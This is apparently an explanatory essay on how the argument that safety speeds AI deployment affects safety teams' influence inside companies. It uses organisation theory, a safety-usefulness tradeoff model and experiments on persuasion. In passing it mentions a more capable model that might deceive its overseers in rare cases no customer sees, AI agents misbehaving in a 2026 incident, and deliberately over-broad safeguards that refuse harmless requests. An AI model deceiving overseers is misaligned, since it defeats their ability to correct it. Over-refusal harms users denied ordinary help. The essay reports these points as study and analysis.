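# What the argument that safety speeds deployment does to safety teams' power inside companies

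## What does it mean to say that safety speeds deployment, and what power do safety teams have?

Technology companies employ safety teams to find and reduce the harm their products do. Some keep intruders out of the company's networks, some remove fraud and abuse from its platform, and others try to make its artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as intended. These teams seldom own a product or bring in revenue, so they have to persuade the people who do. They often use the commercial argument for safety, which is that safety work helps a company release sooner, sell more or lose less. The strongest form of this argument, "safety as an accelerant", is that a company will deploy faster with good safety work than without it.

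The argument that safety speeds deployment appeals to safety staff because it answers the complaint that they only slow things down. But it also gives managers a reason to ask whether each safety measure is commercially worthwhile, and some aren't. A team that makes this argument may gain staff, access and a say over releases, or its authority may come to depend on the commercial benefit and shrink when that benefit does.

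Government officials used the argument before the current AI executives took it up. Elizabeth Kelly directed the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the Commerce Department. In June 2024 she told an Amazon Web Services conference that "safety breeds trust. Trust breeds adoption, and adoption breeds innovation", as Washington Technology's *Balancing innovation and safety* (2024) reported. She was reassuring vendors that the institute did not mean to slow them down. She repeated the argument that August in Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024). Her superior, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, added in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening* that safety work would spare the industry burdensome regulation later. But Raimondo also said that nobody should release a system they cannot certify as safe, a demand that applies whether or not safety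 is good for business. The institute could not enforce that demand because it was not a regulator, and OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for testing voluntarily.

Kelly left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration, saying that the institute's mission was still vital to AI innovation, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). By March there were reports of plans to dismantle the institute. This is weak evidence against the argument, because a new president would have put anything the old one created at risk. Still, the institute was threatened even though part of its public case was that it was useful to industry.

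### Four versions of the claim

The claim that safety speeds deployment can mean quite different things. The simplest version is that safe behaviour makes a product more useful. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued this in a September 2026 post rejecting calls for an industry-wide slowdown (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He said people won't want AI agents that ignore their instructions, so labs have "a strong natural incentive to make their models more aligned". Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and this incentive covers only the part of it that customers notice. For example, a coding agent that deletes the wrong files loses sales. The incentive doesn't cover an agent that helps a criminal break into a hospital, because that agent has done what its user asked. Nor does it cover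 one that works well for a million sessions and would deceive its overseers only in a rare case that no customer ever sees.

A different claim is that safety helps sales because customers buy what they trust, which depends on how safe they believe a product is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, that the company had found "synergies" between its safety research and what businesses want. A Salesforce manager told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce closer to Anthropic because they thought its Claude models were more secure than competitors' models. The British government applies the same argument to the whole economy. In July 2025 it announced a fund for alignment research, arguing that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to adoption (UK government, *AI Security Institute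 launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). By February 2026, when the AI minister Kanishka Narayan repeated the point, the fund had grown from over £15 million to over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*).

It is harder to say how many sales trust brings in. Kahn also found that Claude was winning business customers largely because it outperformed rivals at the tasks they cared about, especially coding. And buyers can check only some of what a safety team does. Outsiders can test how well a model resists misuse, but their tests mostly don't reflect research on how a much stronger model might go wrong.

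Trust can also help a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Amodei writes that once a few had done so, the other companies nearly always took more interest in the practice. This gives a safety team leverage even where customers are indifferent, at least for practices that recruits have heard of.

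The claim is most literal when a company has a release condition, a rule that forbids it to train, launch or keep running a product until a stated safeguard is in place. Finishing the safeguard sooner then means releasing sooner. Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy described solving safety problems as a way to "unlock further scaling", and the company's 2026 releases are an example. In April it released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. General release would have to wait for safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the move from restricted access to a public version took less than three months.

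Anthropic was able to release Fable because of a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for risky requests. When they detect a request about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic explained that it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and said that they affected under 5% of sessions on average. A filter that blocks too much is quicker to build than a precise one, so in this case hurrying made the safeguards stricter, and users with harmless questions got the weaker model's answers. A company in a hurry could as easily be tempted to lower its safety standards. The classifiers also saved time only because Anthropic's rule kept it from releasing the model without them. If it had been willing to do so, building them would have delayed the release.

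Finally, some argue that preventing an accident avoids a longer delay afterwards. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, compared AI with nuclear power, which lost much of its public support after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. It warned that the United States could fall behind after a comparable AI disaster. AI executives seem to take the risk of a backlash seriously. By October 2026, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe, according to Axios reporting relayed by Slashdot's *AI Execs Game Out 'Political Revolt' after a Catastrophic AI Event* (2026).

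This version of the argument is probably the hardest to use inside a single company, because nobody can point to the accident that a team prevented. A backlash would also hit every company in the industry, while only the company that does the prevention work pays for it. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 asking Washington to back an international way of slowing development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the reason in its title as a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

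Public statements often blur these claims together. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the choice between speed and safe products a false one, but also said that a company should pause if it finds its product unsafe. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon Web Services, urged companies in November 2026 to be bold in deployment and said that AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake", according to Moore's *Get the foundation right* (2026). Security chiefs use a friendlier image, a seatbelt that lets the driver go faster. The image matters to safety teams because the power to stop a launch *is* a brake, and the argument that safety belongs in the foundations can be used against that power.

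Some of the same executives also describe safety as a cost. In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under enormous commercial pressure and that its safety work made this harder to bear (Fortune, 2026). He went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had set out to make AI companies compete on safety, but he had come to think that capabilities must now advance more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) argues that the incentive for speed is much stronger than the incentive for safety. It cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, on which the leading labs must earn a profit. These statements are consistent with the idea that safety can sell, because some safety work pays and some doesn't,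 and a chief executive can truthfully talk about either kind.

### The teams and their leverage

Four kinds of team make the commercial argument, from different positions in the company. Security teams protect the company's systems and data. They work under a chief information security officer (CISO), who usually reports to the head of information technology or, in some companies, directly to the chief executive. Trust-and-safety teams set and enforce an online platform's rules against fraud, abuse and harmful content, and tend to belong to operations, policy or legal departments. Responsible-AI teams look for bias, privacy problems and other harms in a company's models and advise the groups that build products. Companies have put these teams in research, policy and product groups. Alignment teams usually belong to the research division, close to the people who train the models.

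At AI companies, safety work overlaps with security and with trust and safety. According to Kahn, Anthropic's safeguards staff fix weaknesses that "red-teamers" find by attacking the model, while a threat-intelligence group investigates suspicious users and has caught Chinese hackers using Claude against infrastructure in Vietnam. Much of this would count as security or trust and safety at other companies. What a team can do alone depends on its position. A threat investigator can often get an account closed the same day, whereas an alignment researcher typically has to wait for somebody else to decide whether to act on a finding.

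Leverage is a team's ability to change what the company does. It has five parts, and a team can have any of them without the others.

| Part of leverage | What a team that has it can do |
|---|---|
| Resources | Hire more investigators, or get computing time for a large experiment |
| Information | See test results and usage records before a launch |
| Choice of work | Spend three months on a failure that no customer has complained about |
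| Right to delay or block | Hold a launch until the product passes a test |
| Protection after losing an argument | Oppose a launch, lose, and keep its budget and its place in the next review |

Information is an easily overlooked source of a safety team's power. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including business traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms, so that its staff could spot attacks spread over many requests. This helped the people who watch for misuse, though privacy-minded customers had reason to dislike it. A team can also lose information without any manager deciding to withhold it. Mills points out that newer models reveal less about how they arrive at their answers, which leaves an alignment team knowing less than it did a year earlier, whatever its budget.

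Protection is the hardest part to observe from outside. In September 2026, an Anthropic employee said publicly that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). An employee who can say that in public has some protection, but trying to stop a launch would test it more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that he was later invited to speak to current employees. Such invitations give him some influence but no vote on a release.

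A safety team's staff and its authority can move in opposite directions. Suppose that ten people must approve every launch at a company. The company expands the team to forty, spreads them among the product groups as advisers and drops the approval step. The team is now four times as large but can no longer stop a launch. A team can also have authority but too few staff to use it well. OpenAI has a safety panel, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that can halt releases. Fortune (2025) reported that one of the company's sharpest critics was cautiously hopeful about the panel in late 2025, particularly if it proved "actually able to hire staff". A panel without its own staff has to rely on what the company tells it, and may never learn that it had a reason to halt a release.

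### The measures that do not pay

When a company adopts a profitable safety measure, an outsider learns little about the safety team's power, because the company had reason to adopt it anyway. The outsider learns more from whether the company adopts measures that cost more than they bring in.

In an invented example, a safety team proposes ten measures. Seven would raise profits, and the other three would cost $1 million, $2 million and $4 million. How many the company adopts depends on its safety budget, meaning the total money, time or usefulness it will give up for safety's sake. With a budget of zero, it adopts seven and can truthfully announce that it follows most of its safety team's advice. With a budget of $3 million, it adopts nine. Neither budget covers the $4 million measure, which may be the one that would prevent the worst accident, because a measure's cost doesn't depend on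 how much harm it prevents.

The hopeful case for the commercial argument depends on carry-over, in which safety teams use the credit they earn from profitable work to win measures that cost the company money. Suppose a security team cuts the wait for its reviews from six weeks to two, and product managers come to respect its judgement. The next time the team asks to delay a launch by a month, they agree. The profitable work has raised the safety budget. But the budget could also stay the same while the company adopts more of the profitable measures. It could even fall, if managers who have heard for years that safety pays for itself start to treat any measure that doesn't as badly designed.

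Carry-over is hard to establish in practice. Almost any measure pays if one counts a disaster avoided ten years later, so it is fairer to judge a measure by what the company expected when it made the decision. The team's record must also be why the company accepted the cost, and a company may have other reasons, such as a law, a recent scandal or a founder's convictions. Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety and security concerns because this was clearly right for people and for the company. That is evidence that Meta was willing to wait, but not that a safety team could make it wait. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but he too has the authority to make the sacrifice he describes. Anthropic bore a real cost when it kept Mythos-level models off general sale for months. This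 would be stronger evidence of its safety staff's power if they had wanted another month, against the wishes of the people selling the model, and had got it.

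## Why would paying its way give a safety team power?

If Anthropic's safety staff had won another month's delay for the Mythos-level models, someone with revenue at stake would have had to give in. Two theories from the 1970s try to explain why one department gives in to another that has no formal authority over it. Both attribute this to dependence. They apply to the commercial argument because a company depends on a team that can remove an obstacle to sales, at least until the obstacle is gone.

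### Being the only people who can fix it

The French sociologist Michel Crozier studied a tobacco factory where the maintenance engineers had far more power than their rank suggested. The engineers dealt with the only serious uncertainty the factory faced, and nobody else knew how to keep the plant running, according to O'Byrne's dissertation on power between departments. In 1989, Hickson recalled in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* that a textbook footnote about Crozier's forthcoming book prompted a team at the University of Alberta to develop and test the idea.

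*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) starts from the division of labour. Each department does part of the work, so each depends on things that others control. The company also cannot be sure that its supplies will arrive, its process will work or customers will buy the product. A department gains power by coping with one of these uncertainties for the others, provided that the uncertainty matters and nobody else could cope with it equally well.

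An AI company's safety team can cope with trouble by preventing it, forecasting it or dealing with it when it comes. The team might train a model not to help with hacking, run tests before launch that show where the model will misbehave, or quickly close abusive accounts. Each of these lets the sales staff make promises to customers that they couldn't otherwise make.

In the theory, a unit's centrality is how much its work matters, and it has two components. Pervasiveness is how many other departments the work involves. Immediacy is how quickly the company's main business would suffer if the unit stopped. O'Byrne contrasts a finance department, whose budgets involve every department but whose absence might not interrupt production, with a purchasing office that has few contacts but could halt a factory as soon as the stock ran out. When Hickson's group tested the theory in small breweries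 and packaging factories, coping with uncertainty contributed most to a department's power, followed by immediacy, the difficulty of replacing the department, and pervasiveness.

That ranking is discouraging for some safety staff. If the researchers who study how a much stronger model might deceive its overseers stopped work, this quarter's releases would go ahead as planned. The next release would stall if the people who run pre-launch tests stopped, but only at a company that forbids releases without the tests. The testers' immediacy therefore comes from a rule that the company made and can drop.

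Suppose a group of hospitals won't buy a model until it passes a security review. While the outcome is in doubt and only the safety team can get the model through, sales managers will listen to the team. The team can lose this influence if the hospitals stop requiring the review, if product engineers or an outside contractor learn to do the work, or if the team does the job so well that it becomes routine. Crozier's engineers would likewise have lost much of their control if the factory had adopted preventive maintenance.

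This gives a safety team that cares most about its power a reason to keep its methods to itself, even though good safety engineering consists largely of documenting methods, automating them and handing them over. But new uncertainties arise much faster at an AI company than in a tobacco factory. If each new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, managers will need the team again, and automating its earlier work will give the team more time for the new problems.

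Later tests gave the theory mixed support. Dulz, in *Characteristics of Perceived Environmental Uncertainty, Task Interdependence* (1976), surveyed the chief executives and the heads of sales, manufacturing and engineering at twelve manufacturing firms. Uncertainty had no significant relationship with a department's power, but the department respondents saw as most critical was also the one they saw as most powerful. Dulz also found that when a firm's whole environment was turbulent, no single department could claim to control what the firm depended on. The same may be true of an AI company, where computing supply, competitors and regulators are all unpredictable at once. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, found partial support for a modified version of the theory among 54 administrators at five universities.

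O'Byrne describes a more damaging result, from a study by Lachman (1989) that measured the same factors twice over two years. Both times, the departments that controlled important uncertainties were the powerful ones. But changes in those factors didn't predict which departments had power later, while earlier power did. Lachman suspected that control over uncertainties was a sign of power rather than its source. If that is right, a respected safety team may keep its standing for years after the obstacle to sales has gone, and a weak team may not gain power by solving an urgent problem.

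Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, found that a unit's power came from its place in the organisation's workflow rather than from the balance of dependence between pairs of units. On this view, a safety team may gain more power from a fixed step in the launch process than from favours that product managers owe it.

### Bringing in the money

Resource dependence theory concerns who supplies what an organisation needs to survive. Salancik and Pfeffer (1974), in *The Bases and Use of Power in Organizational Decision Making*, studied the departments of a large state university in the American Midwest. A department's power correlated most strongly with its ability to win outside grants and contracts, followed by its national prestige and the size of its graduate programme. Power, as rated by department heads, had a correlation of 0.76 with the share of a department's staff paid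 from outside money, but only 0.14 with the amount of undergraduate teaching.

Undergraduate teaching was necessary, but doing a lot of it earned a university department little power. By analogy, a safety team that brings in money should have more power than one that protects people outside the company, however much they need protection. This is the strongest support organisation theory gives the commercial argument. But a sale, unlike a grant to a department, isn't credited to a particular team. Because Claude is strong at coding, a safety team at Anthropic would have to argue for its share of the credit against the people who trained the model and those who sold it.

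The two theories differ over routine work. Suppose a company would lose $50 million in contracts if its safety team didn't renew a certificate every year. Resource dependence theory predicts that the team will be powerful for as long as the contracts last. Strategic contingencies theory predicts that it will have little power, because the outcome is no longer in doubt and other people could do the paperwork. Both predict that the team will lose power if customers stop caring about the certificate.

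The same theory also covers relations between organisations. According to the summary in *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013), outsiders have power over a company if they control resources vital to it. This suggests that the team with the hospital contract is using its customers' power rather than its own. The team can only warn managers that the hospitals will make the company wait. If the hospitals lose interest, the team will lose that power, even if the product is as dangerous as before.

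In a companion paper, Pfeffer and Salancik (1974) reported that the more powerful a university department was, the less its budget and staff depended on its workload and on student demand. Powerful departments could get things that they couldn't have justified by the ordinary criteria. This resembles carry-over, but the departments were getting money for themselves. The study has no case comparable to a safety team asking its company to give up revenue to protect outsiders.

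Salancik and Pfeffer, in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It* (1977), thought it healthy for power to shift as an organisation's problems change. They distrusted formal authority and regulations because these shield an organisation from reality. A release condition is a regulation of this kind. It appeals to a safety team because it still holds when no customer is asking for the safeguard, but it can also outlast the problem it was written for. A company's rule for last year's risk can go on taking up months of staff time while a newer risk has no rule.

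A team may also change to fit the company. Esade's *Small changes on power dynamics can have a big impact* describes a computer model of organisational politics by Daniel Levinthal and Dong Nghi Pham. In the model, departments outside the ruling coalition adapt their policies to its strategy and may come to support it, until a shift in the environment brings another coalition to power. The same could plausibly happen to safety teams, though a simulation can't establish that it does. A team that chooses its projects by what sells will tend to hire people who are good at such projects, and after a few years it may have nobody left who wants to argue for anything else.

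### How much usefulness will a company give up?

These theories explain influence in general, but don't separate the safety measures that benefit the business from the ones that don't. In August 2026, the AI safety group Redwood Research published a model that does. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a developer can make an AI system safer only by giving up some of its usefulness, and will give up only a limited amount. Anyone who wants more safety can invent techniques that provide more of it for the same sacrifice, such as a way of monitoring AI agents that reduces their usefulness less, or can get the developer to accept a bigger sacrifice. Refusing to train an AI model whose risks the company can't control would require a very large sacrifice.

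The post offers several ways to measure usefulness, including speed. For example, a safety precaution might reduce usefulness as much as slowing down all of the developer's staff and computers by 20%.

The model fits two different kinds of developer. One is the "rushed reasonable developer", which has the same values and beliefs as the safety advocate but is in a hurry, perhaps because a rival is a year behind and it would be disastrous if the rival caught up. This developer needs no persuading to use the techniques that reduce risk most for the resources they take. Anything that makes it more capable also tends to raise its safety budget, because each further gain in capability is worth less to it, so it is willing to give up more capability for safety. Redwood Research adds that this effect is weaker in practice, since advances leak to competitors through products, hires and conversations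 at parties.

This is probably the best theoretical support for the idea that commercial success makes a company safer. It applies only if the developer already wants what the safety team wants, whether or not the team has any power.

In the case of "limited political will", the developer cares much less about the risks, but safety-minded people can still influence it. For example, valuable employees might threaten to quit. The company concedes changes up to a limit on their total burden, and the employees choose which changes to ask for, so they get the most safety they can within that limit. Persuasive evidence of danger can raise the limit. A developer that becomes convinced of a risk may even be grateful to the people who pointed it out.

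The commercial argument is attractive to a weak safety team because it can get measures adopted with no safety budget.

The model fails when a company responds to pressure from people who have different beliefs about safety, such as regulators, the public or badly informed staff. The company then looks for the easiest way to satisfy them. Outside risk assessors have to concentrate on what they can justify to their audience, and the company will improve those things. A law may require a particular safeguard that legislators chose years earlier, partly because inspectors could check it. The company can therefore end up choosing a safeguard that outsiders understand over one that would prevent more harm. Redwood Research suspects that these cases matter more than the simple compromises. In such a company, a safety team can't build up general goodwill and has to fight for each measure separately.

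### Would the company have paid for it anyway?

A September 2026 post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, makes a harsher argument. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* assumes that AI companies invest in safety because it protects their brands and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation. A company keeps investing until another dollar spent on safety earns no more than another dollar spent on making its AI more capable. If a company reaches that point with fifty safety researchers, an idealist who takes one of those jobs and trains models not to take harmful actions has "roughly zero" impact, because the company would have hired someone else to do it.

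The post adds a second mechanism that works like a thermostat. Warning signs make companies and governments more aware of risk, so they put more effort into safety. That effort reduces the number of warning signs, and awareness and effort then fall. The post's example is the Hugging Face incident, one of several in 2026 in which AI agents misbehaved. Afterwards, companies saw much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. So even safety work that nobody else would have done may not change the long-run level of effort. A team that prevents every visible accident is in a similar position to Crozier's engineers under preventive maintenance, because it removes the evidence that the company needs it.

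How far the argument holds depends on whether the company knows which safety work pays, and managers often can't know that until somebody has done the work. If a team builds a new filter and discovers that it wins hospital contracts, the company wouldn't have paid for that filter the year before. The team can take credit for the harm the filter prevents up to the time when somebody else would have made the same discovery. Research can also lead the company to invest in more safeguards, by making them cheap enough to be profitable.

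The EA Forum post allows large exceptions to its own argument. People who care about the worst risks may do the job better than a replacement who only wants good scores on safety tests and might hide a model's problems instead of fixing them. Some companies may spend more on safety than commerce requires. The argument also applies much less to work on extinction risk that has little commercial use. With these exceptions, the argument seems largely right about ordinary, profitable safety work by people the company could easily replace.

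The argument also leaves out the influence that may come with the work. A researcher who does something the company would have paid for anyway may still get to attend the launch meeting, and argue there for something the company wouldn't have paid for. But according to strategic contingencies theory, a person whom the company could easily replace has little power, and this researcher is easy to replace if someone else would have done the same work. So a safety team probably gains this influence only if it is clearly better at the profitable work than whoever would have done it instead.

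Safety work could even increase total harm. *Notes on risk compensation*, another EA Forum post, describes how a lab that has become safer may respond by taking more risks, which can offset the benefit partly, fully or more than fully. If a filter halves the harm per session and the company then doubles the number of sessions, the total harm is unchanged. Anyone who promises managers that safety will let them deploy faster should expect some added risk-taking, since the managers fund the safety work in order to deploy faster.

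### Four measures and three rules

A hypothetical company is considering four safety measures, and its choice depends heavily on the rule it uses. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Measure | Cost | Commercial gain | Net result for the company | Harm to outsiders averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | +6 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 9 | +3 | 8 |
| C | 12 | 2 | −10 | 60 |
| D | 20 | 0 | −20 | 30 |

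If every measure must pay for itself, the company adopts A and B and averts 13 units of harm. Suppose it also has a safety budget of 12 for measures that lose money. It can then adopt C, which has a net cost of 10, and the total rises to 73. (Meta's revenue guardrail, a limit on how much income a safety team's actions may cost the company, works in a similar way.) Now suppose that instead of a budget, the company has a release condition that requires any measure averting 50 or more units of harm. It must then adopt C, and it still adopts A and B because they pay for themselves, so the total is again 73.

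Now the market changes and the commercial gains of A and B halve, to 5 and 4.5. A still makes a profit of 1, but B loses 1.5.

| Rule | Adopted at first | Harm averted | Adopted after gains halve | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures must pay | A, B | 13 | A | 5 |
| Budget of 12 for net costs | A, B, C | 73 | A, B, C | 73 |
| Release condition for harm of 50 or more | A, B, C | 73 | A, C | 65 |

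Where measures must pay for themselves, protection falls by more than half, even though the measures work as well as before and outsiders face just as much danger. The budget still covers B and C, which now cost 11.5 together. The release condition protects C but not B, because the harm B averts is far below 50.

The budget does best in this example partly because of the numbers chosen. If C's small commercial gain halved as well, B and C would together cost 12.5, and the company would have to drop one of them. A safety team with the right to choose would keep C, for a total of 65, while a manager who funded the cheapest measures first would keep B, for a total of 13. Managers can also cut the budget in a bad year, and a budget of 9 would no longer cover C.

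The release condition depends on an estimate. If a product manager persuades everyone that C would avert only 45 of harm, C is no longer compulsory, and the company goes back to choosing by profit. The right to make that estimate may matter more to a safety team than the rule does.

None of the three rules gets D adopted, though D would cost 20 and avert 30. Outside pressure might. If a regulator can check D but not C, a company may adopt A, B and D to satisfy the regulator and avert 43, when a cheaper choice would have averted 73. Research could get C adopted. If the team found a way to do C for 1 instead of 12, it would make a profit, and nobody would have to argue about budgets.

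The best case for the commercial argument is carry-over, in which a team uses its success with A and B to persuade the company to accept a budget for C. At first, A and B earn 9 between them and C loses 10, so a company that treats the three as a package pays 1 to avert 73. A team that has already delivered A and B can propose that package to managers and point out that its forecasts were right. A team that began with C would have been asking for 10 from managers with no reason to believe its estimate of 60.

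But only the team's request ties the three measures together, and a manager could keep the gain of 9 and turn down C. Once the gains halve, the package costs 10.5, and a manager who agreed to it when it cost 1 may reconsider. Whether carry-over happens is an empirical question. Good evidence for it would be a company that refused measures like C until its safety team had made it money, then accepted them, with nothing else to explain the change.

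## Does a commercial argument persuade managers better than a moral one?

For carry-over to happen, a safety team has to persuade a manager once, and then again when agreeing will cost money. Management researchers call this kind of persuasion "issue selling". Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford set out the idea in a 1993 theoretical paper on how middle managers compete for top managers' limited attention. Later research on a non-profit hospital defined an issue as any event, development or trend that could affect the hospital's performance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*. This definition leans towards the commercial argument, because a product's harm to outsiders isn't strictly an issue unless it also affects the company's performance.

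The early fieldwork relied on what middle managers remembered and believed. The hospital researchers asked 42 of them about times they had tried to draw top managers' attention to something. In *Reading the wind*, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997) asked managers what made it seem a good moment to raise an issue. The most common answers were top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture, which suggests the listener may matter more than the wording. But neither project could show whether a failed request would have succeeded with a different argument.

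A commercial argument can affect whether managers grant a safety team's request, how they judge later requests, and who wants to work on the team. Most of the evidence concerns only one of these effects, and an argument that helps the team in one way could hurt it in another.

### Winning the request at hand

Employees tend to assume that financial arguments persuade managers. Mayer (2016), a management professor, cited research going back to 1989 in which managers and employees seldom used moral language to influence each other. Responsible-AI staff also say they often argue from business value.

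Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019), in *The money or the morals*, tested whether commercial arguments persuade managers better than moral ones, using three field surveys and an experiment with short written scenarios. According to Retrofit Magazine, more than 400 US employees answered questions about whether they had ever urged their employer to act on a social issue. Michigan Ross, the business school where Mayer and Ashford worked, said the issues included protecting the environment, expanding health care and curbing poverty, and that the researchers counted an attempt as successful if the manager put time or resources into the issue.

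Moral language worked best, especially when employees tied it to the organisation's values or mission. In early results Mayer presented in 2016, the business case had no effect, and the moral case alone helped only sometimes. The differences were at most one point on the rating scale, since Mayer's chart of how managers rated the appeals' effectiveness runs only from 5 to 6.

"No effect" here means that economic language neither helped nor hurt, possibly because nearly everyone uses it, which would leave few people without it for a survey to compare. Employees may also choose their words to suit the listener, and the surveys can't rule this out. Someone who knows that her manager cares about pollution is more likely to make a moral appeal, and also more likely to succeed. The vignette experiment avoids this problem, but its managers were making decisions about a hypothetical budget.

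Moral language seemed to work because managers expected to feel guilty if they refused. A general wish to do good didn't explain the result. This helps explain the advice that Scott Sonenshein, one of the paper's co-authors, gave to Rice Business, which was to listen closely to what the company says about its values, internally and publicly, and then echo it. If a chief executive has promised customers that no model will ship before its safety tests are finished, it is awkward for a manager to turn down somebody who quotes the promise.

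So a safety team may not need the commercial argument to win a single request. But the social issues that employees usually raise, such as corporate volunteering or greener buildings, cost a company little compared with holding back its main product for a month. A manager who feels guilty might find $50,000 for a new test but still refuse to give up $50 million in sales. The surveys also don't show what happens to an employee who keeps making managers feel guilty, and some managers may stop inviting her to meetings.

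### Judging the next request

A commercial argument could win a safety team's current request but make later ones harder to win, by changing what kind of decision managers think they are making, which psychologists call the decision frame. Weber, Kopelman and Messick, in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, suggest that people facing a choice ask themselves, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" A manager who sees a launch as an ethical matter may ask what a responsible engineer would do, while one who sees it as a business matter will probably compare costs with benefits.

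The best-known evidence comes from *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999), which reports three studies of social dilemmas. In a social dilemma, each person does best by not cooperating, but everyone ends up worse off if nobody cooperates (Van Lange, 2013). For example, factories that share a river each save money by dumping waste in it. In the first two studies, people cooperated less under a weak system of penalties than under none. The second study suggested that this happened because the penalties led people to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one.

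Suppose an AI company charges a product group $10,000 from its budget whenever it skips a safety test. Managers who used to think skipping tests was wrong may come to see it as something they can buy cheaply. A safety team that puts a dollar value on every safeguard might have a similar effect. Managers who hear that one filter is worth $3 million may want to know the dollar value of the next one.

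This is a plausible extension of the finding, but Tenbrunsel and Messick varied penalties, not arguments, and didn't test how people responded to a later request. The review chapter *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* describes evidence that penalties make people trust one another's motives less. A sales forecast doesn't have that effect. Managers also tend to identify with their company's goals, so a commercial argument may feel to them like one of their own reasons rather than one imposed by an outsider.

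*Seeing green* (Kouchaki, Smith-Crowe and colleagues, 2013) came closer to testing talk about money. It found that merely exposing people to the idea of money made them more likely to think about decisions in business terms and to behave unethically. This result deserves less weight now than it did in 2013, because other researchers have since failed to reproduce several well-known effects of the same type.

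Research on diversity offers better tests, because companies have long argued that a diverse workforce is good for business. Williams, in *The Social Psychology of Inclusion*, gave decision-makers different reasons for diversity and then had them choose a job candidate. Those who read about profit and performance were less likely to select a Black candidate than those who read about civil rights law. The more effective argument appealed to a legal duty rather than a moral one, which is mildly encouraging for safety teams that rely on a release condition.

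The more specific fear about the commercial argument is that support won by promising a payoff will collapse when the payoff doesn't come. Kauff, Schmid and Christ (2020), in *When good for business is not good enough*, tested almost exactly that in Germany. In three of their four experiments, people read either that diversity brings benefits or that justice requires it. They then read that a particular case of diversity had turned out well or badly, and rated their agreement with statements such as "There are too many refugees living in Germany" from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more prejudice.

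| Subject and number of participants | Argument | Prejudice after good news | Prejudice after bad news | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refugee home in one town (about 300) | Benefits | 2.97 | 3.17 | +0.20 |
| | Justice | 3.25 | 3.57 | +0.32 |
| Refugees in Germany (629) | Benefits | 3.04 | 3.75 | +0.71 |
| | Justice | 3.05 | 3.43 | +0.38 |
| Exchange students (345) | Benefits | 2.57 | 2.95 | +0.38 |
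| | Justice | 2.72 | 2.71 | −0.01 |

If the fear is right, bad news should do more damage among people who had read about benefits. It did so in the second and third experiments in the table, by 0.33 and 0.39 points. In the first, the raw scores moved slightly the other way, and the result depended on whether the researchers adjusted for political views. None of the three differences was statistically significant. If the two arguments worked equally well, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one with exchange students about 6% of the time, and differences at least as large as each of the other two more than 30% of the time.

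The remaining experiment measured people's existing beliefs about diversity instead of giving them an argument. Its 109 participants did a brainstorming task and then read invented feedback on how well their group had done. For most, the feedback described a group of Germans and immigrants, and for the rest, a group of Germans only. The experiment gave only weak support to the idea that failure hurts more when people value diversity for its results. A pilot with 78 students had shown the predicted pattern much more clearly, and effects often shrink in larger samples.

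Kauff and colleagues call their evidence "sporadic and weak", which seems fair. It's still the closest anyone has come to testing whether the commercial argument leaves a safety team vulnerable when safety stops being profitable, and it supports that worry less than pessimists might expect. Part of the reason could be that participants answered questions minutes after reading a paragraph or two, whereas a manager may hear the same argument every quarter for five years.

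In the experiment about the refugee home, people who had read about justice were also more prejudiced overall than those who had read about benefits. Kauff and colleagues suspect that some resented being told their duty at a time when Germans were bitterly divided over refugees. The later experiments didn't show this backlash, but a safety team that lectures product managers during an argument over a launch might well provoke a similar reaction.

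### Who wants to join

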